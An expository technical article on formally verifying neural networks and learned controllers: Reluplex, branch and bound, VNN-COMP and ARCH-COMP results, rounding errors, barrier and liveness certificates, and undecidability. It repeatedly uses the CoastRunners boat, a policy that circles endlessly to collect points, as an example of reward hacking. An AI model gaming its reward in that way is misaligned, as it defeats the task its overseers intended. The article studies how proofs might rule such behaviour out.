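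The equations in the Reluplex paper's running example describe the same absolute-value network, and the query is whether an input in $[0,1]$ can give an output in $[0.5,1]$. All variables start at 0. Reluplex raises the output to 0.5, which forces the first ReLU's output up to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well, and $x$ has to follow. The second ReLU now has input $-0.5$ and output 0, which is correct. Every constraint holds, so $x=0.5$ is a solution, and Reluplex found it without any case split. In the paper's experiments, Reluplex split a ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing it five times.

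Most leading tools now use branch and bound, which Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. The tool first computes bounds that take little compute. If they are inconclusive, it picks a ReLU that could still be either on or off, creates a subproblem for each case and computes the bounds again. Fixing one ReLU tightens the bounds on others, which often fixes them as on or off too. Katz and colleagues often needed to split only about 10 percent of the ReLUs.

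A tool can also split the input region, as in the example above. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how repeated splits leave pieces so small that the linear bounds are usually tight enough. This works better for networks with a few inputs than for networks that read thousands of pixels. Splitting every undecided ReLU leaves one affine function per case, so the method is complete with an exact linear solver, but there may be too many cases for it to finish in practice.

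### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate such a property is NP-complete. One can easily confirm a violating input by running the network on it. But an algorithm that could always quickly find a violating input, or show that none exists, would also make it possible to quickly solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

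The proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and computes "not $x$" as $1-x$. For a clause with the three terms $q_1,q_2,q_3$ it computes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3),$$

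which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network then adds up the results. With $n$ clauses, the total reaches $n$ only if the assignment satisfies every clause, so asking whether the network can output $n$ amounts to asking whether the formula has a solution.

The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the construction has to exclude. If every variable were 0.5, the three terms of each clause would add up to 1.5, each clause would output 1 and every formula would appear to have a solution. The component that Katz and colleagues add to exclude these values does not work as printed. It computes $\max(0,\epsilon-x)+\max(0,x-1+\epsilon)$ and requires a result between 0 and $\epsilon$, but at $x=0.5$ the result is 0, which is allowed. A simple repair is to require $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ to be 0. This expression equals $x$ up to one half and $1-x$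 above it, so it is 0 only at $x=0$ and $x=1$.

The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no tool can settle every such question in time polynomial in the network's size. A particular network may still be easy to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 networks made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Three tools solved all 100, even though the networks were built with the same construction used to prove that the problem is hard in general.

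Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network into one that gives the same outputs but is harder to verify, because more of its ReLUs can be either on or off. Some training methods instead aim to produce networks that are easier to verify.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system used a table of over 2 GB to map sensor measurements to advice, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 networks that take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five options, and the one with the lowest score becomes the advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier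 certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out bad advice for inputs between the tested ones.

General-purpose solvers performed poorly on these networks. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, two SMT solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and the optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds.

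The realistic properties took much longer. Reluplex proved two properties for 42 networks, both stating that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within certain ranges. Another property required the score of "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total and timed out on four. Larger input regions could also take far longer to verify. Around one test point, proving that disturbances of up to 0.01 never change the advice took 6 seconds, while proving it for disturbances of up to 0.1 took four hours.

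Reluplex also found violations. One property stated that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and 35 networks violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the property. Another violation revealed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

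By 2025, three tools could solve all 186 ACAS Xu instances within 116 seconds each, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Reluplex had needed days for some of these instances and never finished others, though it ran on different hardware, so the times aren't directly comparable. None of these results prove that an aircraft following the network's advice avoids a collision. Katz and colleagues left that proof for future work.

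### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP is the field's annual competition. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and all tools run on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 and an undecided instance earns nothing. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it. The organisers scale the points so the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The main track in 2025 had 16 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 1,600.

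| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Wrong, no tolerance | Wrong, tolerance $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

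The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and processes many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. It solved all 1,080 instances of a benchmark with small text classifiers. It could not determine whether the property held in 71 of 200 instances on CIFAR-100, where networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters classify small photographs, or in 27 of 180 instances on a benchmark that sets short time limits.

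The networks ranged from about 100 parameters, for the smallest of those made from 3-SAT formulas, to 138 million for the image classifier VGG16 in the extended track. But the difficulty of a proof also depends on the size of $X$, and some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel change. Vision transformers share their basic architecture with language models, but the benchmark that included them used two networks with under 80,000 parameters and at most three layers, which its proposers had shrunk to make verification easier. The text classifiers have about 4,000 parameters each and take their input from a larger language model that the proofs don't cover. A language model that plays the gridworld boat race is therefore far too large for these tools.

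Some results in the "proved" column are not proofs. SobolBox samples inputs, optimises from the most promising ones and reports a property as proved if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. The competition still accepted 1,122 of them because the correct answer is usually not known in advance and no other tool had supplied a valid counterexample.

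On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs of 190 of the 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported violations of 29, so the two tools must conflict on at least 19. This may be because NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. To catch such errors, the organisers include a benchmark in which every instance has a hidden counterexample, so any proof reported on it is likely to reveal a bug.

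### Rounding errors

The last two columns of the table differ because of rounding. Most verification methods reason about real numbers, but a deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Consider the network

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+100{,}000{,}000)-100{,}000{,}000$$

for $x$ between 1 and 2. Over the real numbers, $y$ equals $x$, so it is always at least 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding $x$ changes nothing and the output is 0. A proof that $y\ge 1$ is correct for the mathematical network and wrong for the program. Trained networks rarely have such extreme weights, but much smaller errors can matter when an output lies close to the boundary of $Y$.

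At VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results. In one, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property in the evaluation environment, and the other allowed a deviation of $10^{-6}$. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, so more of the reported proofs counted as wrong.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that allowing any tolerance when checking a counterexample changes the problem. One tool may correctly prove the original property while another finds an input that violates only the loosened version. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input has to meet its constraints exactly. If the output meets its constraints only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets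 its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof. The organisers also fixed the software versions and ran the networks on ordinary processors. This makes the results reproducible but doesn't show what the same network would output on a different chip.

Rounding also affects the tools. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so it used floating-point numbers. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness, so their ACAS Xu results are strong evidence but not strictly proofs. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds remain valid under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

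One remedy is to prove a slightly stronger bound than necessary. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.01, a real-number proof that $y\le 1.49$ guarantees $y\le 1.5$ for the deployed program. For the absolute-value network, linear relaxation already gives $y\le 1$, which leaves more than enough margin. But someone has to work out the rounding error bound for the deployed program, and in the example with 100 million, the error can be as large as 2.

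### Newer tools and learned policies

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, when the competition had thirteen tools and 3,618 instances. In second place was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. An AI-written tool can contain bugs like any other, and a single bug can produce a false proof. Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal that tools should have to output their proofs, which would allow a separate and much simpler program to confirm them.

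Much current research is about choosing better splits. Davis and colleagues have the tool try out several candidate splits, each followed by a second split, before it commits to one. In one version, a candidate that settles $a$ other ReLUs in one case and $b$ in the other scores $ab/(a+b+1)$. Settling five in each case scores about 2.3, while settling nine in one and one in the other scores about 0.8, because the case with only one settled would still need most of the computation.

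Adding this method to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, raised the number of instances it solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235, but hardly changed the number on most of the others. With the same addition, α,β-CROWN ran about 15 to 24 percent faster on the instances that needed splitting and solved two more in total. The extra computation saves time only on hard instances. One of these went from 538 seconds to 66, while an easy one went from 0.2 seconds to 2.5. These gains are useful, but even on the benchmark where Marabou improved most, 188 of the 235 instances remained unsolved.

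For policies trained by reinforcement learning, Marzari and colleagues compared verification tools on ACAS Xu and on three control tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and bringing an aircraft back into formation. The policies were plain ReLU networks that choose from a short list of actions, and the tools checked whether sensor noise could change the choice. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu. On the control tasks, tools based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of instances grew, with α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl among the most promising. Related methods measure how much of the input space leads to unsafe actions.

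Policies with memory are harder to verify, because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before. A proof would have to cover every internal state that some history can produce. Marzari and colleagues point out that existing methods can't distinguish those states from impossible ones, so they may report violations that could never occur.

### What these proofs can do about reward hacking

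Most of the properties in these benchmarks concern robustness, and a policy that steers a boat in circles in the lagoon can be as robust as one that finishes the race. Proofs that a network never takes a forbidden action are more useful, but only if the hack depends on an action that is always wrong in some recognisable situation.

For the gridworld boat, such a property could be that the network never moves anticlockwise off an arrow tile. The grid is small enough for an engineer to check this by running the network on every observation. With continuous sensors, a verification tool could prove a similar rule for ranges of position and speed. The property would rule out stepping back and forth on a tile, but not pushing against a wall.

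If the policy takes images as input, even describing $X$ is difficult. Nobody can define "all images in which the boat is in the lagoon" by giving a range for each pixel, so image benchmarks usually cover small changes to particular images. A VNN-COMP benchmark for aircraft taxiing avoids this problem with a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The generator's output feeds into the controller, so the tool can treat both networks as one with only four inputs. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

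The same methods could also help with a learned reward, which is a network that scores behaviour. A tool could try to prove that the reward stays below some value throughout a region of bad outcomes. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification format introduced in the 2026 competition, can also express properties that compare two runs of a network. An engineer could use it to check whether the reward ever rises when the number of collisions rises and everything else stays the same. A proof that it never does would mean that no policy, including any that later training might produce, could exploit the reward in this way. This would work only for small reward networks whose inputs have a clear meaning, and none of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe tests a reward network.

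No single turn by the CoastRunners boat is wrong. A boat heading for the finish might also turn left in the lagoon. The turn is part of a hack only because the boat repeats it endlessly, and a property of one decision can't express that repetition.

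## Proofs about the policy acting over time

A run can end badly even if every decision in it follows a sensible rule. Suppose a tool proves that a driving policy never accelerates within 10 metres of a wall. The car may still reach the 10-metre mark at 20 metres per second. If its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the wall without ever breaking the rule. To rule out this crash, or the endless circling in the lagoon, a proof has to cover the closed loop

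$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\pi(x_t)),$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\pi$ is the policy and $f$ is now the environment model.

### Computing the reachable states

Reachability analysis follows a set of states at once. The tool starts with the set of all allowed starting states and uses the methods for single decisions to bound the actions the network can choose anywhere in that set. It then uses the environment model to bound the next state, and repeats the procedure with those bounds as the new set. If the starting set and the $T$ sets after it all avoid the unsafe region $U$, no trajectory enters $U$ within $T$ steps. If the environment changes continuously, the tool must also bound the states between decisions.

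Each computed set may contain some impossible states, and the next step treats them as real. For example, suppose a boat is $x$ metres from the centre of a channel and moves sideways by $u$ metres at each step, so $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$. Its policy is the small network

$$u = 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

which equals $-0.5x$, so the true distance halves at every step. A tool that tracks only ranges starts from $|x|\le r$ and concludes that $|u|\le 0.5r$. It has lost the fact that $u$ always points back towards the centre, so its bound on the next distance is $1.5r$. If the boat starts within 1 metre of the centre, the bound after $t$ steps is $1.5^t$ metres. After ten steps the boat is within a millimetre of the centre, but the tool's bound is 58 metres.

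Splitting the starting set helps, but requires many pieces. The computed width of each piece also grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so it takes 58 pieces to keep each one no wider than the original interval after ten steps. With four such variables, splitting each range into 58 pieces would make about 11 million boxes.

Better tools keep a formula for how the action depends on the state. If the tool remembers that $u=-0.5x$, it gets $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t$ with no error. Real networks aren't linear, so each step still adds some error $\epsilon$, and the closed loop stretches or shrinks the earlier error by some factor $a$:

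$$e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+\epsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_t=\epsilon\,\frac{a^t-1}{a-1}\quad\text{if } e_0=0 \text{ and } a \ne 1.$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, the error never exceeds 0.02 when $a=0.5$, but it reaches 11.6 after 50 steps when $a=1.1$. Policies that pull nearby trajectories together are therefore much easier to verify than policies that let them drift apart.

### Induction and certificates

Bounded model checking puts $k$ copies of the network and the environment model into a single query, and a solver checks whether any starting state leads into $U$ within $k$ steps. If the query encodes every ReLU exactly, no over-approximation builds up. But the query grows with $k$, and the result covers only those $k$ steps. For a network with 40 ReLUs, a 12-step check contains 480 ReLUs and doesn't cover step 13.

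The method called $k$-induction removes the time limit. It first checks that no run enters $U$ in its first $k$ states. It then checks that whenever $k$ states in a row are outside $U$, the next one is too. The second check must cover every state, including those the policy would never reach. With $k=1$ it fails for the car, because a car one metre from the wall at 20 metres per second hasn't crashed yet but is about to. If 20 metres per second is the top speed and the policy always brakes in time when it still can, a car that can no longer stop crashes within four seconds. With one-second steps, five safe states in a row then rule out a crash at the next step, so the check succeeds with $k=5$.

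A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that separates the states a run can reach from the unsafe ones. It has to meet three conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
B(x)&\le 0 &&\text{for every starting state } x,\\
B(x)&>0 &&\text{for every } x\in U,\\
B(f(x,\pi(x)))&\le 0 &&\text{for every } x \text{ with } B(x)\le 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

A run starts where $B\le 0$ and each step keeps it there, so it never enters $U$. The tool has to check the third condition on the whole region where $B\le 0$, which usually includes many states that no test has visited.

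For the boat in the channel, let $U$ be all positions more than 2 metres from the centre, and take $B(x)=|x|-1$. The third condition requires a boat within 1 metre of the centre to remain there after one step. Even the tool that tracks only ranges can prove this if it splits the region at 0. For $x$ in $[0,1]$, the action lies in $[-0.5,0]$, so the next position lies in $[-0.5,1]$, and the other half is symmetrical. This one-step proof holds for all time, while the ten-step calculation with the same tool gave a bound of 58 metres. No error builds up in the one-step proof because the tool never feeds its own bounds back in.

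Manganaris and colleagues describe the usual way to find $B$, which is to train a second network as the certificate and penalise it wherever a sampled trajectory violates a condition. They point out that the trained certificate may still violate the conditions between samples, so a verification tool has to check it afterwards. Engineers can also use barrier functions at run time to override unsafe actions.

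### Proving that the task gets finished

"Never enters $U$" is a safety property, and any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "Eventually finishes" is a liveness property. Watching a run for a limited time normally can't refute it, because the boat might still finish later. A barrier certificate can't prove it, since a boat that stays tied to the dock never enters $U$ but also never finishes.

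A liveness proof needs a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall for ever. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, combine such a quantity with a barrier. Their certificate is a function $V$ with constants $\alpha>\beta\ge\gamma$ and $\epsilon>0$. It is at least $\gamma$ everywhere, at most $\beta$ at the start and at least $\alpha$ in $U$. For every state $x$ outside the goal region with $V(x)\le\beta$, it also satisfies

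$$V(x)-V(f(x,\pi(x)))\ge\epsilon.$$

Because $V$ starts at or below $\beta$ and never falls below $\gamma$, the run reaches the goal within $(\beta-\gamma)/\epsilon$ steps without entering $U$. For the boat in the channel, suppose the goal is to get within 0.1 metres of the centre, and $V(x)=|x|$. Outside the goal, each step reduces $V$ by at least 0.05, so a boat that starts within 1 metre of the centre reaches the goal in at most 20 steps, though it actually takes at most four.

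No policy that loops forever outside the goal region can have such a certificate, because $V$ would have to be lower each time the loop returned to the same state, where its value must be the same. If the goal region is the finish line, the proof rules out circling endlessly in the lagoon, however many points that earns. The step limit also rules out circling for a long time before finishing. But the conditions stop applying once the run reaches the goal, so the proof doesn't cover anything the boat does afterwards.

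Mandal and colleagues tested several methods on a task in which a 12-kilogram spacecraft must dock with another in two dimensions. The state is two position coordinates and two velocities. The original controller had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verifying it took a long time, and in many regions the tool found counterexamples for every $k$ they tried. In one counterexample, the craft moved steadily away from its target for many steps before turning round.

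They then redesigned the controller to make it easier to verify. They cut each hidden layer to 20 ReLUs, started training runs within 5 metres of the target instead of 150, and changed the reward to favour more direct approaches. They used $k$-induction to check whether, after some number of steps $k$, either the distance $|x|+|y|$ or the speed $|\dot x|+|\dot y|$ has fallen by more than $\epsilon$. They divided positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis, with velocities up to 0.2 in each direction, into 71 regions. Marabou proved the property in all 71, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 12. The slowest region took 72 minutes.

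The abstract presents this as a verified liveness property, but Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the craft docks. A craft could alternate forever between being 10 metres away at speed 0.1 and 5 metres away at speed 0.2. Its distance falls from the first state and its speed falls from the second, so it satisfies the property without arriving. Mandal and colleagues propose to prove next that a craft moving towards its target always gets closer by more than $\epsilon$ within some number of steps. As written, this wouldn't prove docking either, because the alternating craft satisfies that property too. A proof of docking also has to show that the craft doesn't move away again.

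Certificates worked better, and *Safe and Reliable Training* describes them as the group's most complete results to date. The group trained the controller and $V$ together, used Marabou to search for states that violated the conditions, added those states to the training data, and repeated this until Marabou found none. The companion paper, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), extends the method to larger regions by chaining several simpler certificates.

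Reachability analysis failed on the same task. Working forwards from the start, the group couldn't find a sequence of sets that ended inside the docking region. Working backwards from the docking region, they struggled to compute large enough sets of states that lead there. They also tried dividing the state space into cells and drawing an arrow from one cell to another if some state in the first could lead to the second. If the arrows formed no cycles and never left the area, the craft would have to reach the docking region. But an arrow may end at one state in a cell while the next arrow starts from another, so the graph contains paths that no real craft can follow. The group kept finding cycles even with smaller cells, and every cell had a path leading out of the area.

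### Finding loops in robot navigation

Verification tools can also search for loops. whiRL (2021), a tool for learned controllers in computer networks, used Marabou for bounded model checking, and its successor whiRL 2.0 added $k$-induction. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) applied Marabou to a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. The network's nine inputs are seven distance readings and the direction and distance of the target. Two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs lead to three actions: move forward, turn left or turn right.

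The next sensor readings generally can't be predicted without a map, so Amir and colleagues considered only loops in which the robot turns on the spot. The sensors are 30 degrees apart and each turn is 30 degrees, so six of the seven readings shift by one position after a turn. If the robot returns to an exact earlier state, it will repeat the same turns forever because the policy is deterministic. A finite query can therefore refute a liveness property here. Finding a loop that alternates between left and right takes two steps, and finding a full rotation takes 12.

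One study trained 780 robot navigation policies, all of which had reached the target in at least 96 percent of training runs. Marabou found that 778 of them could collide with an obstacle they could have avoided or get stuck in a loop. Of the 260 policies trained with each algorithm, all of the DDQN policies, 214 of the PPO policies and 145 of the Reinforce policies could get stuck in a loop of alternating left and right turns. These numbers count policies with at least one bad input, so they don't measure how often a robot would get stuck. About 10 percent of the queries, all of them about 12-step rotations, timed out after 12 hours.

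The loops were not reward hacking. The reward function gave points for progress towards the target and subtracted a small amount at each step, so a robot turning on the spot lost points. The same query would find such a loop even if it earned points, because the query doesn't refer to the reward.

Amir and colleagues also compared policies from different stages of the same training run. Some policies avoided the full rotation early in training but lost this ability later, which happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. A proof that the earlier policy avoids the full rotation would not have held for the later one.

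### The ARCH-COMP benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools for verifying closed-loop systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report the latest results for neural controllers in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, covering four tools and 12 benchmarks. The table shows seven of the benchmarks. The number of decisions is the time horizon divided by the time between the network's actions.

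| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Horizon | Decisions | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 50 | All four tools proved it |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 50 | Three tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 50 | Two tools proved it |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 30 | Two tools proved it |
| Airplane | 12 | not stated | 2 s | 20 | Three tools refuted it |
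| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | 40 | Unsolved |
| CartPole | 4 | not stated | 10 s | 500 | One tool proved it for a smaller starting set |

Each controller has at most a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers. Several benchmarks require the system to reach a goal by a deadline. The navigation robot, for instance, has to avoid an obstacle and be in the goal region after six seconds. The deadline lets reachability analysis check that the system eventually reaches the goal, and such a proof would rule out a policy that circles to collect points instead of arriving.

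The methods differed widely on the quadrotor. The tool CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the starting ranges to a hundredth of their size.

Training can make a controller much easier to verify. For the navigation task, the organisers supplied a second controller of the same size, trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds and the standard controller in 412 seconds.

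The docking benchmark only requires the craft to stay under a speed limit for 40 seconds, not to dock. The limit rises with the craft's distance from the target. Simulations suggest that the controller meets this requirement, but the sets that CORA computed grew too large to prove it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The narrow margin probably also contributes. At the nearest starting point, about 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the craft may start at up to 0.396, so even a small over-approximation includes a violation. JuliaReach proved the property for craft that start at no more than half the original velocities.

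CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, is hard to verify because the network acts every 0.02 seconds and the tool has to bound 500 decisions in a row. CORA solved it after reducing each starting range to 40 percent of its width. With four variables, that leaves about 2.6 percent of the original volume of starting states.

The ACAS Xu proofs did not show that an aircraft following the network's advice stays clear of other aircraft. Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, checks this in a simplified setting. The pilot may respond to each piece of advice with any of several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach did not cover every combination of these choices, but assumed the pilot follows a fixed rule. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, both proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and found a violation if the pilot always picks the one that brings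 the two aircraft closer together.

Timing assumptions can also change the result. The tool immrax assumes that the network adjusts its action continuously, while the benchmark lets the network adjust it only at fixed intervals. On a pendulum task, immrax found a violation of a property that the other three tools proved. These results can both be correct because they concern different environment models.

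Progress from one year to the next was slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools on 12 benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues kept the same benchmarks the next year and found that the returning tools solved essentially the same ones as before. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut the time for one proof from 232 seconds to 66.

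### What undecidability rules out

A tool can in principle settle any safety question about a fixed number of steps if the network and the environment model are both piecewise affine with finitely many pieces. Unrolling the loop produces one larger network, so the question becomes like those about single decisions, which are NP-complete.

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem changes. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that loops built from the function $\sigma(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$, the same function as the toy steering rule, can simulate any computer program. The idea is to store the program's memory in the digits of a number. To store a stack of bits, write the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1, and read the result as a base-4 fraction $q$. The top bit is then

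$$b=\sigma(4q-2).$$

Replacing $q$ with $4q-2b-1$ removes the top bit $b$, and replacing it with $(q+2c+1)/4$ adds a new bit $c$. Two such stacks can represent the memory tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each pass through the loop carries out a fixed part of the computation.

Now let $U$ be the set of states in which the program has halted. Deciding whether the loop ever enters $U$ is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. So no tool can be sound, complete and certain to finish on all unbounded loops of this kind.

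The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits, which real computers don't have. A deterministic loop on a real computer has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat one, and in principle someone could check it by running it from every starting state until a state repeats. But four 32-bit numbers already have $2^{128}$ combinations, too many to try in practice.

Rice's theorem doesn't make it impossible to prove how a given program behaves, although people sometimes cite it as proof that nobody can verify an AI system. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Proofs about individual programs are still possible. The barrier certificate for the boat in the channel, for example, is a complete proof about one network in one environment,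 for all time. A tool can also stay sound by sometimes returning "unknown", and engineers can choose networks that they can verify, as Mandal and colleagues did.

Undecidability does mean that any sound proof system will fail to prove some safe loops safe. Otherwise a program could simulate a loop while searching for a proof of its safety, and it would always eventually find either a violation or a proof, which would solve the halting problem. But nothing suggests that useful controllers tend to be among these loops. In the docking benchmark, the horizon is only 40 decisions, and the tools failed because of over-approximation.

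### Memory, cameras and unknown environments

All the ARCH-COMP controllers are feedforward networks, which have no memory and take the state of the system they control as input. If a policy has memory, the values it stores are part of the closed loop's state. Adding 64 memory values to the docking task would raise the number of state variables from 4 to 68, and splitting each variable's range once would produce $2^{68}$ boxes, or about $3\times10^{20}$. For a language model agent, the memory includes the text so far, which grows at every step. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have begun to apply reachability analysis to transformers, but many current tools handle only feedforward networks of modest depth.

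With camera input, the loop also needs a function that gives the possible images for each state. A learned image generator, like the one in the taxiing benchmark, could provide this, but any looseness in the bounds on the image would carry over to the bounds on the next state, and so to those on the next image.

An unknown environment is a more basic problem, because the conditions for a certificate contain $f$, and a tool can't check them between samples without knowing or bounding $f$. Manganaris and colleagues list not needing an explicit model as an advantage of certificate methods, but this applies only to training, which can use sampled trajectories. An inaccurate model can also be exploitable, as the theorems on environment models showed.

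If engineers can at least bound the model's error, they can use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute the states from which a controller can stay safe however the error varies within those bounds. The traditional method solves an equation on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the grid has $10^8$ points for the four variables of the docking task and $10^{24}$ for the twelve of the quadrotor. Neural networks can approximate the solution with much less computation, but the result is a proof only if someone also verifies the approximation.

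An environment model for CoastRunners would have to describe the game, including collisions with other boats and the reappearing targets. The ARCH-COMP tools instead work with environments that a few equations can describe.

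## Systematic testing by execution paths

A tester can run CoastRunners itself, without needing equations for it. The hard part is choosing which runs to make. For ordinary programs, software engineers do this systematically by finding an input for every path the program can take. ReLU networks also have paths, so researchers have tried to apply the same method to them.

### Paths through a small program

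Take a program with five lines:

```
u = 3*x - 6
if u > 0: y = u
else: y = 0
if y == 297: y = -1
return y
```

Let $x$ be any whole number from 0 to 999,999, and suppose line 4 is a bug. It changes the output only when $x=101$, so a test with a random $x$ has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing it.

Symbolic execution runs the program with $x$ left as an unknown. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) explains that the tool explores both branches at each "if" and adds each branch's condition to that path's formula, called the path condition. A solver then looks for an input that satisfies the whole formula. For the path with $u>0$ and $y=297$, it solves $3x-6=297$ and returns 101, which exposes the bug. For $u>0$ and $y\neq 297$ it might return 5, and for $u\le 0$ and $y\neq 297$ it might return 0. The remaining combination is impossible because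 $y$ is 0 whenever $u$ isn't positive, so three tests cover every path.

Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") works from actual runs. It might start with $x=5$, record the path this input takes, reverse the last condition and solve for an input that takes the other branch, which is again 101.

Running one test on a path shows much less than solving for the whole path. The input 5 shares its path with 999,995 other values of $x$, and the program returns $3x-6$ for all of them. If the output must stay below two million, $x=5$ passes the test, but a solver that checks the whole path finds that the program returns 2,999,991 for $x=999{,}999$.

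### The same method on a ReLU network

Lines 1 to 3 of the program compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-6)$. DeepCheck, the tool that Gopinath and colleagues built, translates a whole ReLU network into a program of this kind, with one "if" for each neuron. Choosing a network path fixes every branch. Each condition is then a linear inequality in the inputs, so the inputs on that path form a polytope, a region with flat sides. On this region the network computes a single affine map:

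$$\{x : Cx\le d\},\qquad f(x)=Ax+b.$$

Linear programming can find the largest output on such a region, or show that no input takes the path at all.

Suppose a tool has to prove that the output of the toy steering rule $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$ never exceeds 1.5 for $x$ between 0 and 2, which simple ranges could not prove. It starts at $x=0.5$, where the first ReLU is on and the second is off. This path covers the inputs from 0 to 1, where the output is $x$ and so is at most 1. The tool then switches the second ReLU on and solves for a new input, say 1.5. The new path covers the inputs from 1 to 2, where the output is always 1. Switching the first ReLU off would need a negative $x$, so no other paths remain and the property holds.

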